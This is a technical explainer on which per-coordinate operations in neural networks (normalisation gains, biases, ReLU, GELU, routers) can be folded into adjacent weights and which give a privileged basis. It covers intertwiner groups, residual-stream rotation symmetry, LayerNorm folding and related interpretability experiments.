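# Which per-coordinate operations in a neural network can be folded into its weights, and which single out a basis

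## Coordinates, bases and the operations that act one coordinate at a time

A neural network is a function built from layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each list is a vector, its entries are coordinates, and their values for a particular input are the layer's activations. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which mixes the coordinates together. But a network also contains many small operations that act on each coordinate separately, such as multiplying it by its own learned number, adding a constant to it, or replacing it with zero if it is negative. Engineers can merge some of these operations into a neighbouring matrix without changing what the network computes. Others cannot be merged this way, and they tie the computation to particular coordinates. The difference matters for interpreting a single coordinate, because coordinate 7 of a layer may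 have no meaning of its own if nothing in the network distinguishes it from some mixture of coordinates 7 and 8.

### Why the axes between two linear maps are arbitrary

A linear map takes a column vector x to y = Wx, where W is a matrix. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and row i of W holds the weights for entry i. If vectors are stored as rows instead, the matrix goes on the right and products run in the opposite order. A basis is a set of axes for measuring a vector, and a change of basis multiplies the vector's coordinates by an invertible matrix A. This loses no information, since multiplying by A⁻¹ recovers the original coordinates. Rotations and reflections are the changes of basis that preserve lengths and angles. Their matrices, usually written Q, are orthogonal, meaning QᵀQ is the identity.

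Now let one linear map follow another. For any invertible A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

The right-hand side describes a second network with different weights but the same output for every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could show which version came first. The vector in the middle was h = W₁x and is now Ah. Suppose h has two coordinates, the first large for plural nouns and the second large for animals. A 45-degree rotation turns them into (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and (h₁ + h₂)/√2, and the rewritten second matrix undoes the rotation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Multiplying them by a random invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse leaves the model's outputs unchanged but gives the embeddings entirely different coordinates.

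An activation function between the two maps removes most of this freedom. ReLU, for example, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x)ᵢ = max(0, xᵢ). It sends both (1, −1) and (1, −3) to (1, 0). Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees first gives (2, 0)/√2 and (4, −2)/√2, which ReLU sends to (2, 0)/√2 and (4, 0)/√2. The original network gives the same output for both vectors, so to make up for the rotation, a new second matrix would have to send these two results to the same place. But the second result is twice the first, and a linear map doubles its output when its input doubles, so the outputs can agree only if both are zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible matrices can be applied before a given activation function and undone by another matrix after it.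 These form the function's intertwiner group. For ReLU, they are the matrices that reorder the coordinates and scale each by a positive factor.

### The order of operations in a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block holds an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The running vector to which each layer adds its output is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

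r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output of block i, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is its feed-forward output and r⁽⁰⁾ is the token's embedding.

In the common design, pre-norm, each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives the pattern as x + F(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation and F is the attention or feed-forward layer, and names GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among the models that use it.

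1. Normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, the usual choice now, divides x by the root mean square of its entries, RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), and then multiplies the result entry by entry by a learned vector γ, the gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean beforehand and adds a learned bias afterwards.
2. Readers, the linear maps that take the stream as their input, multiply the normalised vector. In attention they produce a query, a key and a value for each token.
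3. The layer does its own computation. Attention compares queries with keys to decide how much of each token's value to pass on. A feed-forward layer applies an activation function to a hidden vector that is usually several times wider than the stream.
4. A writer, a linear map whose output joins the stream, brings the result back to the stream's width.
5. The layer adds that result to the unnormalised x.

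After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more, and a final reader, the unembedding, turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, write out the whole feed-forward step for models of the Llama type. With Norm(x) = x/RMS(x), ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and σ for the activation function, it is

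x + W_down( σ(W_gate(γ ⊙ Norm(x))) ⊙ W_up(γ ⊙ Norm(x)) ).

W_gate and W_up are readers and W_down is the writer. This line contains three kinds of coordinatewise operation: the gain γ, the function σ, and the product ⊙ of two hidden vectors.

Some models use a different order. OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output, instead of its input, before the addition, and Gemma 3 normalises both (Raschka, 2025, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*). The position of the normalisation affects which gains can be folded into the weights.

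In the pre-norm design, only normalisations, linear maps and additions act on the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and concludes that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. In column notation, a rotation Q turns each matrix W that writes to the stream into QW and each matrix W that reads from it into WQᵀ. Only the normalisation lies between the stream and the matrices that read it, so only the normalisation could break the symmetry at that point, as *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes. The division inside RMSNorm preserves the symmetry. A rotation doesn't change length, so RMS(Qx) = RMS(x), and dividing before or after the rotation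 gives the same vector. *ARO* (2026) uses this to derive an exact symmetry that couples all the layers of a transformer. The argument does not cover RMSNorm's gain, which scales each coordinate separately.

### What a privileged basis is, and why interpretability researchers care

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other axes. The term comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. Researchers need units to study, and single coordinates are the easiest to obtain because they come with the model and can be found without any extra training. They are a sensible choice only if the features of the input that the network represents (for example, that a noun is plural or that a text is in French) have some reason to line up with them.

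In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues sort a transformer's internal vectors by whether they have a privileged basis. Tokens, attention patterns and the hidden activations of the feed-forward layers have one, while the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not. They advise against looking for "neurons" in the second group. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether a coordinate has a meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it has one. A network may pack more features into a layer than the layer has coordinates, which is called superposition, and one coordinate then responds to several unrelated things.

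An experiment by Arora and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the choice of vector matters. They looked for the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, searching the same feed-forward layers just before and just after the writer. The sets before the writer were about 100 times smaller, even though the writer is a linear map and only recombines the hidden coordinates. They hypothesize that the activation function privileges the hidden coordinates, whereas the output coordinates are arbitrary.

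Later results from the same model family give some support for starting with the hidden coordinates, which are single neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The feed-forward parts of those layers contain 86,016 neurons. Switching off all of them except the six and four others that are active on most kinds of text hardly changed the predictions. The median KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, was 0.053, compared with 4.99 when only the six were switched off. But across all held-out prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons found this way could account for even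 one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of cases.

### The operations, and the puzzle they pose

The table lists the relevant operations. F stands for an attention or feed-forward layer, and x̂ for a vector after the division step of a normalisation.

| Operation | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation gain | γ ⊙ x̂ = diag(γ)x̂ | Multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number |
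| Bias | x + b | Adds a learned constant to each coordinate |
| LayerScale | x + diag(λ)F(x) | Scales each coordinate of a layer's output before the addition |
| ReZero | x + αF(x) | Scales the whole output by one learned number |
| Gain after an output normalisation | x + γ ⊙ Norm(F(x)) | Scales each coordinate of an output that the layer has just normalised |
| Coordinatewise nonlinearity | max(0, xᵢ), for example | Applies the same curved or kinked function to each coordinate |
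| Gate | σ(W_g x) ⊙ u | Multiplies each coordinate of u by a number computed from the input |
| Router | the k largest entries of W_r x | Chooses which sub-networks process a token |

In the table, a gain is fixed after training and multiplies by the same numbers whatever the input, while a gate recomputes its multipliers for each input. ReZero is a borderline entry because it multiplies all coordinates by the same number, but it occupies the same place in a block as LayerScale. The router belongs to mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few per token. According to Raschka, each such layer in DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts and runs nine, one that is always on and eight that the router selects. A router compares coordinates with one another instead of treating each separately, but it is still strongly tied to specific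 axes because each of its coordinates stands for a particular expert.

On paper every gain looks tied to the axes too. γ₇ multiplies coordinate 7 and no other, and a rotation of the vector would seem to leave γ₇ attached to the wrong thing. But look at what comes next in a pre-norm block. The reader W multiplies the scaled vector, and

W(γ ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(γ))x̂.

Folding an operation means absorbing it into a neighbouring linear map so that the network computes the same function without it. For example, a gain γ applied just before a weight matrix W can be folded by replacing W with W diag(γ) and deleting the gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that gains in pre-norm models add nothing to the range of functions a model can express. ReLU also acts on one coordinate at a time, but it cannot be folded into a matrix in this way.

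The literature does not agree on which of these operations single out a basis. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) lists LayerNorm, biases and elementwise nonlinearities together as the reasons a full transformer block is not invariant under arbitrary changes of basis. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) classifies per-channel normalisation gains as privileged objects that the weights cannot absorb. That seems to conflict with the equation above and with the 2021 paper of Elhage and colleagues, which folds every part of LayerNorm except the division into the adjacent weights. The conflict arises partly because "absorb" can mean two things. If the gain must stay a separate list of d numbers, a rotated model generally has no equivalent gain, because Q diag(γ)Qᵀ is not usually diagonal. If the gain can be folded into the weights before the rotation, this problem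 does not arise.

### What the architecture allows and what training produces

All of this concerns which networks compute the same function. Whether a trained network lines up with its axes is a separate question, and people often confuse the two, partly because they use "privileged basis" for both.

Activations sometimes align with the directions that an activation function singles out. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along axes he chose instead of the standard ones. In one example, a layer of 24 neurons had 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and showed no preference for the standard axes. Bird excluded other influences by training without normalisation and with plain gradient descent with momentum, so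 the activation function is the likely cause. The networks are tiny, but they show fairly clearly that activations don't inherently favour the standard axes.

A trained transformer's residual stream can favour some coordinates even when the architecture doesn't. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a transformer of about 200 million parameters whose normalisation had a single learned scale instead of a separate gain for each coordinate. They applied the same random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss, initially about 3.02, rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds, so the architecture has no preferred axes. Yet before the rotation, a few coordinates of the stream carried values far larger than the rest, which a random choice of axes would have spread out.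 Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each weight.

Some authors now use the term chiefly for this second phenomenon. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) describes a stream with no rotational preference before training and a privileged basis after it, meaning axes whose statistics differ from those of the others. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, 2026) reports that the raw coordinates of a transformer's hidden states can be used to detect concepts, with no learned dictionary of directions. This result does not refute the symmetry argument behind the 2021 advice not to look for neurons in the stream. A rotated copy of the model would still compute the same function with different raw coordinates, and the symmetry argument does not predict where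 training leaves the features, which is what Nalagatla's result concerns.

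## A test for whether an operation singles out coordinates

Whether a gain ties a network to its axes depends on what an analyst may change. The test in this section leaves the operation exactly as it is and changes only the linear maps around it. Call the operation φ and put it between two linear maps, so that the network computes

W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The test consists of two questions.

1. Does a change of basis pass through φ? An invertible matrix A passes if some invertible matrix B gives φ(Ax) = Bφ(x) for every x. Changing the basis before φ then has the same effect as some other change of basis after it.
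2. Can the neighbouring maps absorb A and B? This depends on where φ sits, because each side needs a linear map that can take the matrix in.

If every A passes and the neighbours can absorb it, φ gives no coordinate a special role. If rotations that mix coordinates fail, φ ties the network to particular axes. The matrices that pass form a group, called the intertwiner group of φ, because their products and inverses also pass.

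### How the group produces equivalent weights

Between two linear maps, absorbing is easy. Replace W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹. The new network computes the same thing as the old one, because

W₂B⁻¹φ(A(W₁x + b₁)) = W₂B⁻¹Bφ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁).

In a deeper network without skip connections, every hidden layer can have its own change of basis. Layer i then has weights AᵢWᵢBᵢ₋₁⁻¹ and bias Aᵢbᵢ, and its activations are Bᵢ times the old ones.

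This small example uses some numbers from Godfrey and colleagues. Let φ be ReLU, W₁ = diag(1, 2) and W₂ = diag(3, 1), with no biases, so that the network sends (x₁, x₂) to (3 ReLU(x₁), 2 ReLU(x₂)). Let A have rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), so that it sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 2x₁), swapping the coordinates and doubling one of them. Since ReLU(2x₁) = 2 ReLU(x₁), we have ReLU(Ax) = A ReLU(x), and A passes the test with B = A. The new first matrix has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), the new second matrix has rows (0, 3/2) and (1, 0), and the network with these matrices computes the original function.

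A bias needs a slightly looser condition. If φ(x) = x + b, then φ(Ax) = Ax + b, and no matrix B alone turns x + b into this unless A happens to leave b where it is. Adding a constant solves the problem:

φ(Ax) = A(x + b) + (b − Ab).

So the test should allow B to be affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector c. The next linear map can absorb c if it has a bias. Every A then passes through a bias, because a bias only moves the origin.

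### A gain passes and ReLU does not

Take the gain γ = (3, 1) and the 90-degree rotation R, which has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The order of the two matters: diag(γ)R has the rows (0, −3) and (1, 0), while R diag(γ) has the rows (0, −1) and (3, 0). It is tempting to conclude that the gain breaks the symmetry. But the test does not require B to equal A. It only requires that some B exists, and

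B = diag(γ) R diag(γ)⁻¹

works, because B diag(γ) = diag(γ)R. Here B has the rows (0, −3) and (1/3, 0). For x = (1, 2), rotating first gives (−2, 1) and then, after the gain, (−6, 1). Applying the gain first gives (3, 2), which B also sends to (−6, 1). The same formula works for any invertible A in place of R, so a gain passes every change of basis. B is usually not a rotation even when A is one, which doesn't matter if a linear map comes next and can absorb any invertible matrix.

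The formula divides by the gains, so it fails if one of them is zero. With γ = (3, 0), the gain sends the vector (0, 1) to zero, but rotating the vector first gives (−1, 0), which the gain sends to (−3, 0). No B can turn zero into that. A zero gain can still be folded into the next matrix W, because replacing W with W diag(γ) involves no division. The change of basis A then turns the folded matrix into W diag(γ)A⁻¹. An analyst should therefore fold first and change the basis afterwards. A linear operation immediately followed by a linear map never singles out coordinates, even when it fails the formal definition because no invertible B exists.

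For ReLU, let R be the 45-degree rotation and let x = (0, −1). Then ReLU(x) = 0, so B ReLU(x) = 0 for every matrix B. But Rx = (1, −1)/√2, so ReLU(Rx) = (1/√2, 0). Therefore no matrix B satisfies ReLU(Rx) = B ReLU(x) for all x. Adding a constant c to the right side doesn't help, because setting x = 0 gives c = 0.

### The groups of common activation functions

Putting the standard basis vectors into φ(Ax) = Bφ(x) one at a time gives the columns of B. For ReLU, B is then A with its negative entries set to zero. This B is only a candidate, because other vectors, such as (0, −1) above, may still rule it out.

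Godfrey and colleagues prove that for nearly any activation function σ applied to each entry, nothing passes except a reordering of the coordinates combined with a scaling of each one. The function has to be neither constant nor linear, and differentiable except at finitely many points. The proof differentiates both sides of φ(Ax) = Bφ(x), which gives, for every i and j,

σ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼσ′(xⱼ).

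Suppose row i of A had two non-zero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. Varying xₖ with xⱼ fixed would then change the left-hand side, because the slope σ′ of a nonlinear function is not constant, but would leave the right-hand side the same. So each row of A has a single non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. The argument also holds when B is affine, because the constant c vanishes on differentiation.

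The remaining question involves only scalars: for which a is there a b such that σ(ax) = bσ(x) for every x? The answer depends on σ. In the table, LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero, as ReLU does. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

| Activation function | Matrices A that pass | Matching B |
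|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Permutations | A |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive scalings | A |
| LeakyReLU, slope other than 1 | Permutations with positive scalings | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−x²/2) | Permutations with sign flips | A with each entry replaced by its absolute value |
| Power xᵈ, d at least 2 | Permutations with non-zero scalings | A with each entry raised to the power d |
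| GELU | Permutations | A |

These groups assume that the next map, B, has no bias. If it has one, flipping the sign of a coordinate also passes the test for the sigmoid, because the sigmoid of −x is 1 minus the sigmoid of x. Every rotation that mixes coordinates still fails.

ReLU and GELU differ less in practice than in the table. Godfrey and colleagues measured how far GELU(λx) lies from λ GELU(x) for x drawn from a standard Gaussian. The root-mean-square difference grows with λ, approaching a slope of about 0.127. Rescaling a neuron and undoing it in the next layer therefore changes the network's output somewhat with GELU and not at all with ReLU.

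For ReLU, the group and the coordinate axes determine each other. The matrices that pass are exactly those that map the set of positive half-axes to itself. Conversely, Godfrey and colleagues show that if every matrix in the group maps some finite set of directions to itself, those directions must all lie along coordinate axes. Any other direction has at least two non-zero coordinates, and stretching one of them by different amounts produces infinitely many new directions. In this precise sense, ReLU singles out the standard axes. GELU's group contains only permutations, which also leave the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) in place. GELU therefore still blocks the mixing of coordinates, but its group does not distinguish the axes from every other direction.

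### Grades of outcome

The test's results fall into four grades, which differ in what an analyst can learn from a vector of activations. If two networks compute the same function but their activations differ in some property, the function alone cannot give that property a meaning.

| What passes | Examples | What the function can give meaning to |
|---|---|---|
| Every invertible matrix | Linear maps, biases, gains without zeros | Neither single coordinates nor lengths and angles |
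| Only orthogonal matrices | Activation functions that depend on a vector's length alone | Lengths and angles, but not single coordinates |
| Only permutations with scalings | ReLU, LeakyReLU | Single coordinates, but not their relative sizes |
| Only permutations | GELU | Single coordinates and their sizes |

In the last two rows, the numbering of the coordinates is still arbitrary, so neurons 7 and 8 could be swapped, but neither could be replaced by a mixture of the two. Tanh allows permutations and sign flips, which puts it between the permutations-only and orthogonal grades, but it does not allow the scalings that ReLU does. The division inside RMSNorm belongs in the orthogonal grade, except that it also allows an overall rescaling.

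The grades can't all be ranked from weak to strong. For example, the changes of basis that pass through ReLU include stretching one coordinate, which is not orthogonal, but exclude a 45-degree rotation, which is. When several operations act on the same vector, a change of basis has to pass through all of them, so the allowed changes are those in the intersection of the operations' groups.

Researchers who compare the insides of two networks must also choose which changes of basis to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the measures they use and sorts them by this choice. Permutations and orthogonal matrices preserve the distances and angles between the activation vectors for different inputs, while a general invertible matrix preserves neither. The survey describes a debate in which Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should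 ignore every invertible matrix, since a linear layer directly afterwards could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these changes of basis affect training. They added that if a layer has more coordinates than there are test inputs, a measure that ignores every invertible matrix treats all full-rank representations as the same. They preferred measures that ignore only orthogonal matrices.

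The objection about training applies to the whole test, because the test concerns the functions networks compute, not how they learn them. Godfrey and colleagues note that their theory leaves out weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but generally changes the penalty, so weight decay favours some of these equivalent networks over others. The theory also leaves out any implicit bias of the training algorithm. The optimiser Adam, for example, treats a rotated copy of a network differently from the original.

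### One change of basis for a whole residual stream

In a network without skip connections, each hidden layer has its own matrix A. A residual stream removes most of this freedom. Suppose that the stream arrives at a block as r, and the block adds F(r). Now try to use the basis A before the block and a different basis A′ after it. The incoming stream is Ar. The block's readers can undo A and its writer can apply A′, so the block adds A′F(r). But the skip connection copies Ar unchanged, and the sum is

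Ar + A′F(r).

In the new basis it should be A′r + A′F(r). The two agree for every r only if A = A′, as Godfrey and colleagues argue. No matrix on the skip path can convert one basis into the other, so every layer that reads from the stream or writes to it has to use the same A.

This affects both questions of the test. The shared A must pass through every operation that acts on the stream. A single ReLU applied to the stream in one block would restrict A to permutations and scalings in every block, even if the other blocks contained only linear maps. An operation whose output is added directly to the stream has no linear map after it to absorb B. Its output must already be in the stream's basis, so B must equal A, which is stricter than requiring that some B exists. The gain γ = (3, 1) from the earlier example fails this condition for the 90-degree rotation, because the B that matched the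 rotation was a different matrix, so the gain could not be used here unchanged. If a linear map comes directly before the gain, an analyst can avoid this problem by folding the gain backwards into that map.

Hidden vectors inside a block, such as the neurons of a feed-forward layer, are separate from the stream and have their own changes of basis. Changing the basis of one, for example by rotating the stream or permuting the neurons, does not affect the other.

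### Whether failing the test shows in trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues first checked the algebra on small image classifiers. They trained a convolutional network without skip connections on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached an accuracy of about 87%. They then picked one layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix A that mixed or rearranged its channels, which are the coordinates in such a network. In some runs A was a random element of ReLU's group, made up of a random permutation and random positive scalings. In others it was a random orthogonal matrix. They froze the network up to and including this layer, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs and recorded the resulting drop in accuracy, which they call the rotation penalty.

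Over ten repetitions, the penalties were much smaller for matrices from ReLU's group than for orthogonal matrices. With a matrix from ReLU's group, a single new matrix in the next layer can restore the original function exactly. No matrix can do so in the orthogonal case, because ReLU has removed a different part of the information from the one the network had learned to discard. Godfrey and colleagues reasonably describe the experiment as a sanity test. It confirms that the later layers can undo one kind of change and not the other, but it would probably give the same result in a network whose features did not line up with its channels.

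Godfrey and colleagues' stitching experiments are more informative about alignment. Stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, with a small trainable layer between them. If the stitched network works well, the small layer has translated one network's activations into the other's. They trained the same architecture many times from different random starting points, to an accuracy of about 91%, and stitched 32 pairs. When the stitching layer could be any linear map, the stitched networks lost almost no accuracy. When it could only reorder and rescale channels, they lost less than about 10 percentage points at every ReLU layer but one.

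For n channels, such a layer has only n scaling factors and a choice of ordering, while even a rank-one linear map has 2n − 1 free parameters. Yet the rank-one maps did significantly worse. If training placed features in arbitrary directions, two networks would differ by something like an arbitrary rotation, which reordering the channels could not undo. The result therefore suggests that ReLU aligns features with the coordinate axes to a considerable degree. The general linear map did better still, so the neurons of one network are not simply those of the other in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues think this is consistent with neurons responding to several unrelated things.

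By contrast, the blocks of a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, do not end in an activation function, so none acts on the stream between blocks. Godfrey and colleagues stitched five pairs of these transformers after each block and found large penalties for stitching layers that only reorder and rescale, as the theory predicts for a stream that is free to rotate. The results for residual networks with ReLU were less clear. Stitching inside a residual block generally led to larger penalties than stitching between blocks, even with an arbitrary linear map. Godfrey and colleagues relate this to the skip connection, which carries part of the signal around the stitch. They also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU and raised its slope towards 1, where it becomes the identity, but accuracy fell from about 89% to 42% as the slope rose, and they found the results hard to interpret.

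The most direct evidence about interpretability comes from counting channels that respond to recognisable concepts. Bau and colleagues' method for doing this, network dissection, uses images in which people have marked the pixels that show particular colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each channel, it selects the regions with the top 0.5% of the channel's activations and compares them with the marked regions. A channel counts as a detector of a concept if the overlap is more than 4% of the combined area. Bau and colleagues found fewer detectors after rotating the activations of an older image classifier so that the axes no longer matched its neurons. Godfrey and colleagues later repeated this with three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rotating step by step from the original axes towards a random set of axes.

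| Network | Activation function on the residual output | Share of interpretable units as the rotation grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Falls |
| ResNet-50, modified | None | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rises |

The modified ResNet-50 is a better control than ConvNeXt, a newer design, because it differs from the ordinary ResNet-50 mainly in lacking the ReLU at the end of its residual blocks. It still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The output's axes are better places to look for concepts than random axes when ReLU acts on the output, but not when nothing does, which agrees with the test.

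But there are reasons for caution. The two networks without the activation function had far fewer channels that matched a concept in any basis, so a rotation had fewer matches to remove. The theory also predicts that these networks have no preference for the original axes, but it does not explain why random axes did better in ConvNeXt and in a convolutional layer inside the residual blocks of the modified ResNet-50. Godfrey and colleagues call this result surprising and offer no explanation. They conclude that ReLU's group may justify researchers' focus on single neurons, but only in layers with suitable activation functions.

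### Activation functions without preferred axes

A cleaner comparison would change the symmetry of the activation function and leave the rest of the network alone. Bird's autoencoders, described in the previous section, showed that activations follow the axes of the activation function when he moves them. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, went further and removed the axes altogether. He compared the usual tanh, which acts on each coordinate, with an isotropic version that acts only on a vector's length:

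φ(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Since orthogonal matrices preserve length, φ(Qx) = Qφ(x) for every orthogonal Q. The two functions agree exactly along the coordinate axes and differ everywhere else.

Bird trained five small autoencoders with the ordinary tanh and five with the isotropic tanh to reconstruct CIFAR images through a layer of 18 neurons. He examined the activations before any activation function was applied to them, so tanh could not have shaped them directly. With the ordinary tanh, they gathered during training into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them. With the isotropic tanh, they spread out fairly smoothly. The plots show only activations that lie close to a plane through two of the axes. The number of these activations, summed over all such planes, rose during training from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with the ordinary tanh, but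 stayed near 2,000 with the isotropic tanh.

The symmetry group explains why both axes and diagonals appear, but not which will appear in a given network. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs maps axes to other axes and diagonals to other diagonals, so the group preserves both sets of directions.

Bird traces the effect to the gradients that train the layers before the activation function. Backpropagation through the ordinary tanh multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the slope of tanh at that coordinate, which changes the gradient's direction in a way that depends on the axes. The isotropic function also changes the gradient, but the change depends only on the direction and length of the activation vector.

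Comparing LeakyReLU with an isotropic counterpart gave results similar to those for tanh, even though the two functions share little apart from acting on each coordinate. The symmetry is therefore a more likely cause than some peculiarity of tanh. Isotropic networks did form clusters in a deeper autoencoder, but these mostly did not line up with the axes, and Bird attributes them to the images. The isotropic networks also reconstructed images more accurately in most of the tests, a finding Bird treats as preliminary, so this task does not seem to require the alignment.

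The evidence is mainly visual. Bird's plots combine many planes that share the same axes, and they can show faint alignment even for random Gaussian data, though it is weaker than the beams. He studied layers of at most 32 neurons and used isotropic functions that he regards as placeholders. He expects transformers to be the hardest case because many different operations act on their activations at once.

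If a network consists only of linear maps and isotropic functions, an analyst can choose its hidden axes freely. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this freedom to simplify a trained network. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition W₂ = RΛQᵀ, in which R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Because the orthogonal factors pass through the isotropic function φ on either side, he can move them into the neighbouring layers:

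W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) = W₃Rφ(Λφ(QᵀW₁x + Qᵀb₁) + Rᵀb₂).

The middle layer is now diagonal, so each neuron connects to a single neuron in the next layer. In a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the rewriting changed the outputs by less than 0.001% on average, about as much as rounding errors would. Doing the same to every other layer of a deep, wide network removes close to half of its parameters without changing its function. With ReLU or GELU this is impossible in general, because R and Q could only permute the neurons and, at most, rescale them.

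In such a network, a neuron is an axis that the analyst chose, and there is no reason to expect it to have meaning before that choice. Bird demonstrated the method only for plain feed-forward networks, aiming to check the mechanism rather than compete with standard designs. There is also no general proof yet that networks with isotropic activations can approximate any continuous function, although such a proof exists for networks with ordinary activations.

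## Gains and biases in normalisation layers

In a pre-norm transformer, only the normalisations limit an analyst's choice of axes for the residual stream. LayerNorm averages over the coordinates and gives each one its own gain and bias, but all of it except one division folds into the neighbouring linear maps. The parts that fold include the mean subtraction and the per-coordinate scaling, which *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) cites as reasons why standard normalisations do not commute with rotations.

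### LayerNorm in four steps

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, write LayerNorm one coordinate at a time, using the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries. Writing LayerNorm as four operations on the whole vector helps with folding.

1. Subtract the mean. This is multiplication by the matrix M = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the column of d ones. The product 11ᵀx/d is a vector that has the mean of x in every entry.
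2. Divide by the root mean square of what remains. This is the vector's length divided by √d, and it equals the standard deviation of the entries of x.
3. Multiply by the gain γ, which is multiplication by diag(γ).
4. Add the bias β.

With Norm(x) = x/RMS(x) as before, the four steps together are

LN(x) = diag(γ) Norm(Mx) + β.

For x = (1, 5, 3), the mean is 3, and subtracting it gives Mx = (−2, 2, 0). The root mean square of Mx is 1.633, and dividing by it gives (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Zhang and Sennrich introduced RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and usually has no bias in current language models. They point out that the two normalisations agree exactly when the mean is already zero, which makes it possible to turn one into the other.

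### Folding everything except the division

The gain and the bias come after the division, so they fold forwards into the readers. For a reader with matrix W and bias b,

W(diag(γ) Norm(Mx) + β) + b = W diag(γ) Norm(Mx) + (b + Wβ).

The folded reader has weights W′ = W diag(γ), where γᵢ multiplies column i of W, and bias b′ = b + Wβ. Every reader that takes the output of this normalisation must be folded the same way: the query, key and value matrices after the normalisation in front of attention, W_gate and W_up in front of a gated feed-forward layer, and the unembedding after the last block. A reader without a bias needs one if β is not zero. In the unembedding, Wβ adds a constant to the score of each word in the vocabulary, whatever the input.

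All of this assumes that the scaled vector feeds only into linear maps. A gain whose output goes directly into the residual stream or another normalisation layer needs separate treatment.

The mean subtraction has to fold in the other direction. It comes before the division, and the divisor is RMS(Mx), so moving M past the division would change the number that the network divides by. But the stream is a sum of the embedding e and the outputs of all the writers so far, and M is linear:

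Mx = Me + (MW₁z₁ + Mb₁) + (MW₂z₂ + Mb₂) + …

Here Wᵢ and bᵢ are the matrix and bias of writer i, and zᵢ is its input. If we replace every embedding vector e with Me, every writer matrix W with MW and every writer bias b with Mb, the stream x becomes Mx at every depth. Mx always has zero mean, so subtracting the mean again changes nothing (M² = M), and that step can be removed from every LayerNorm. The network loses only the mean of the stream, which each LayerNorm would have removed before the stream reached any reader.

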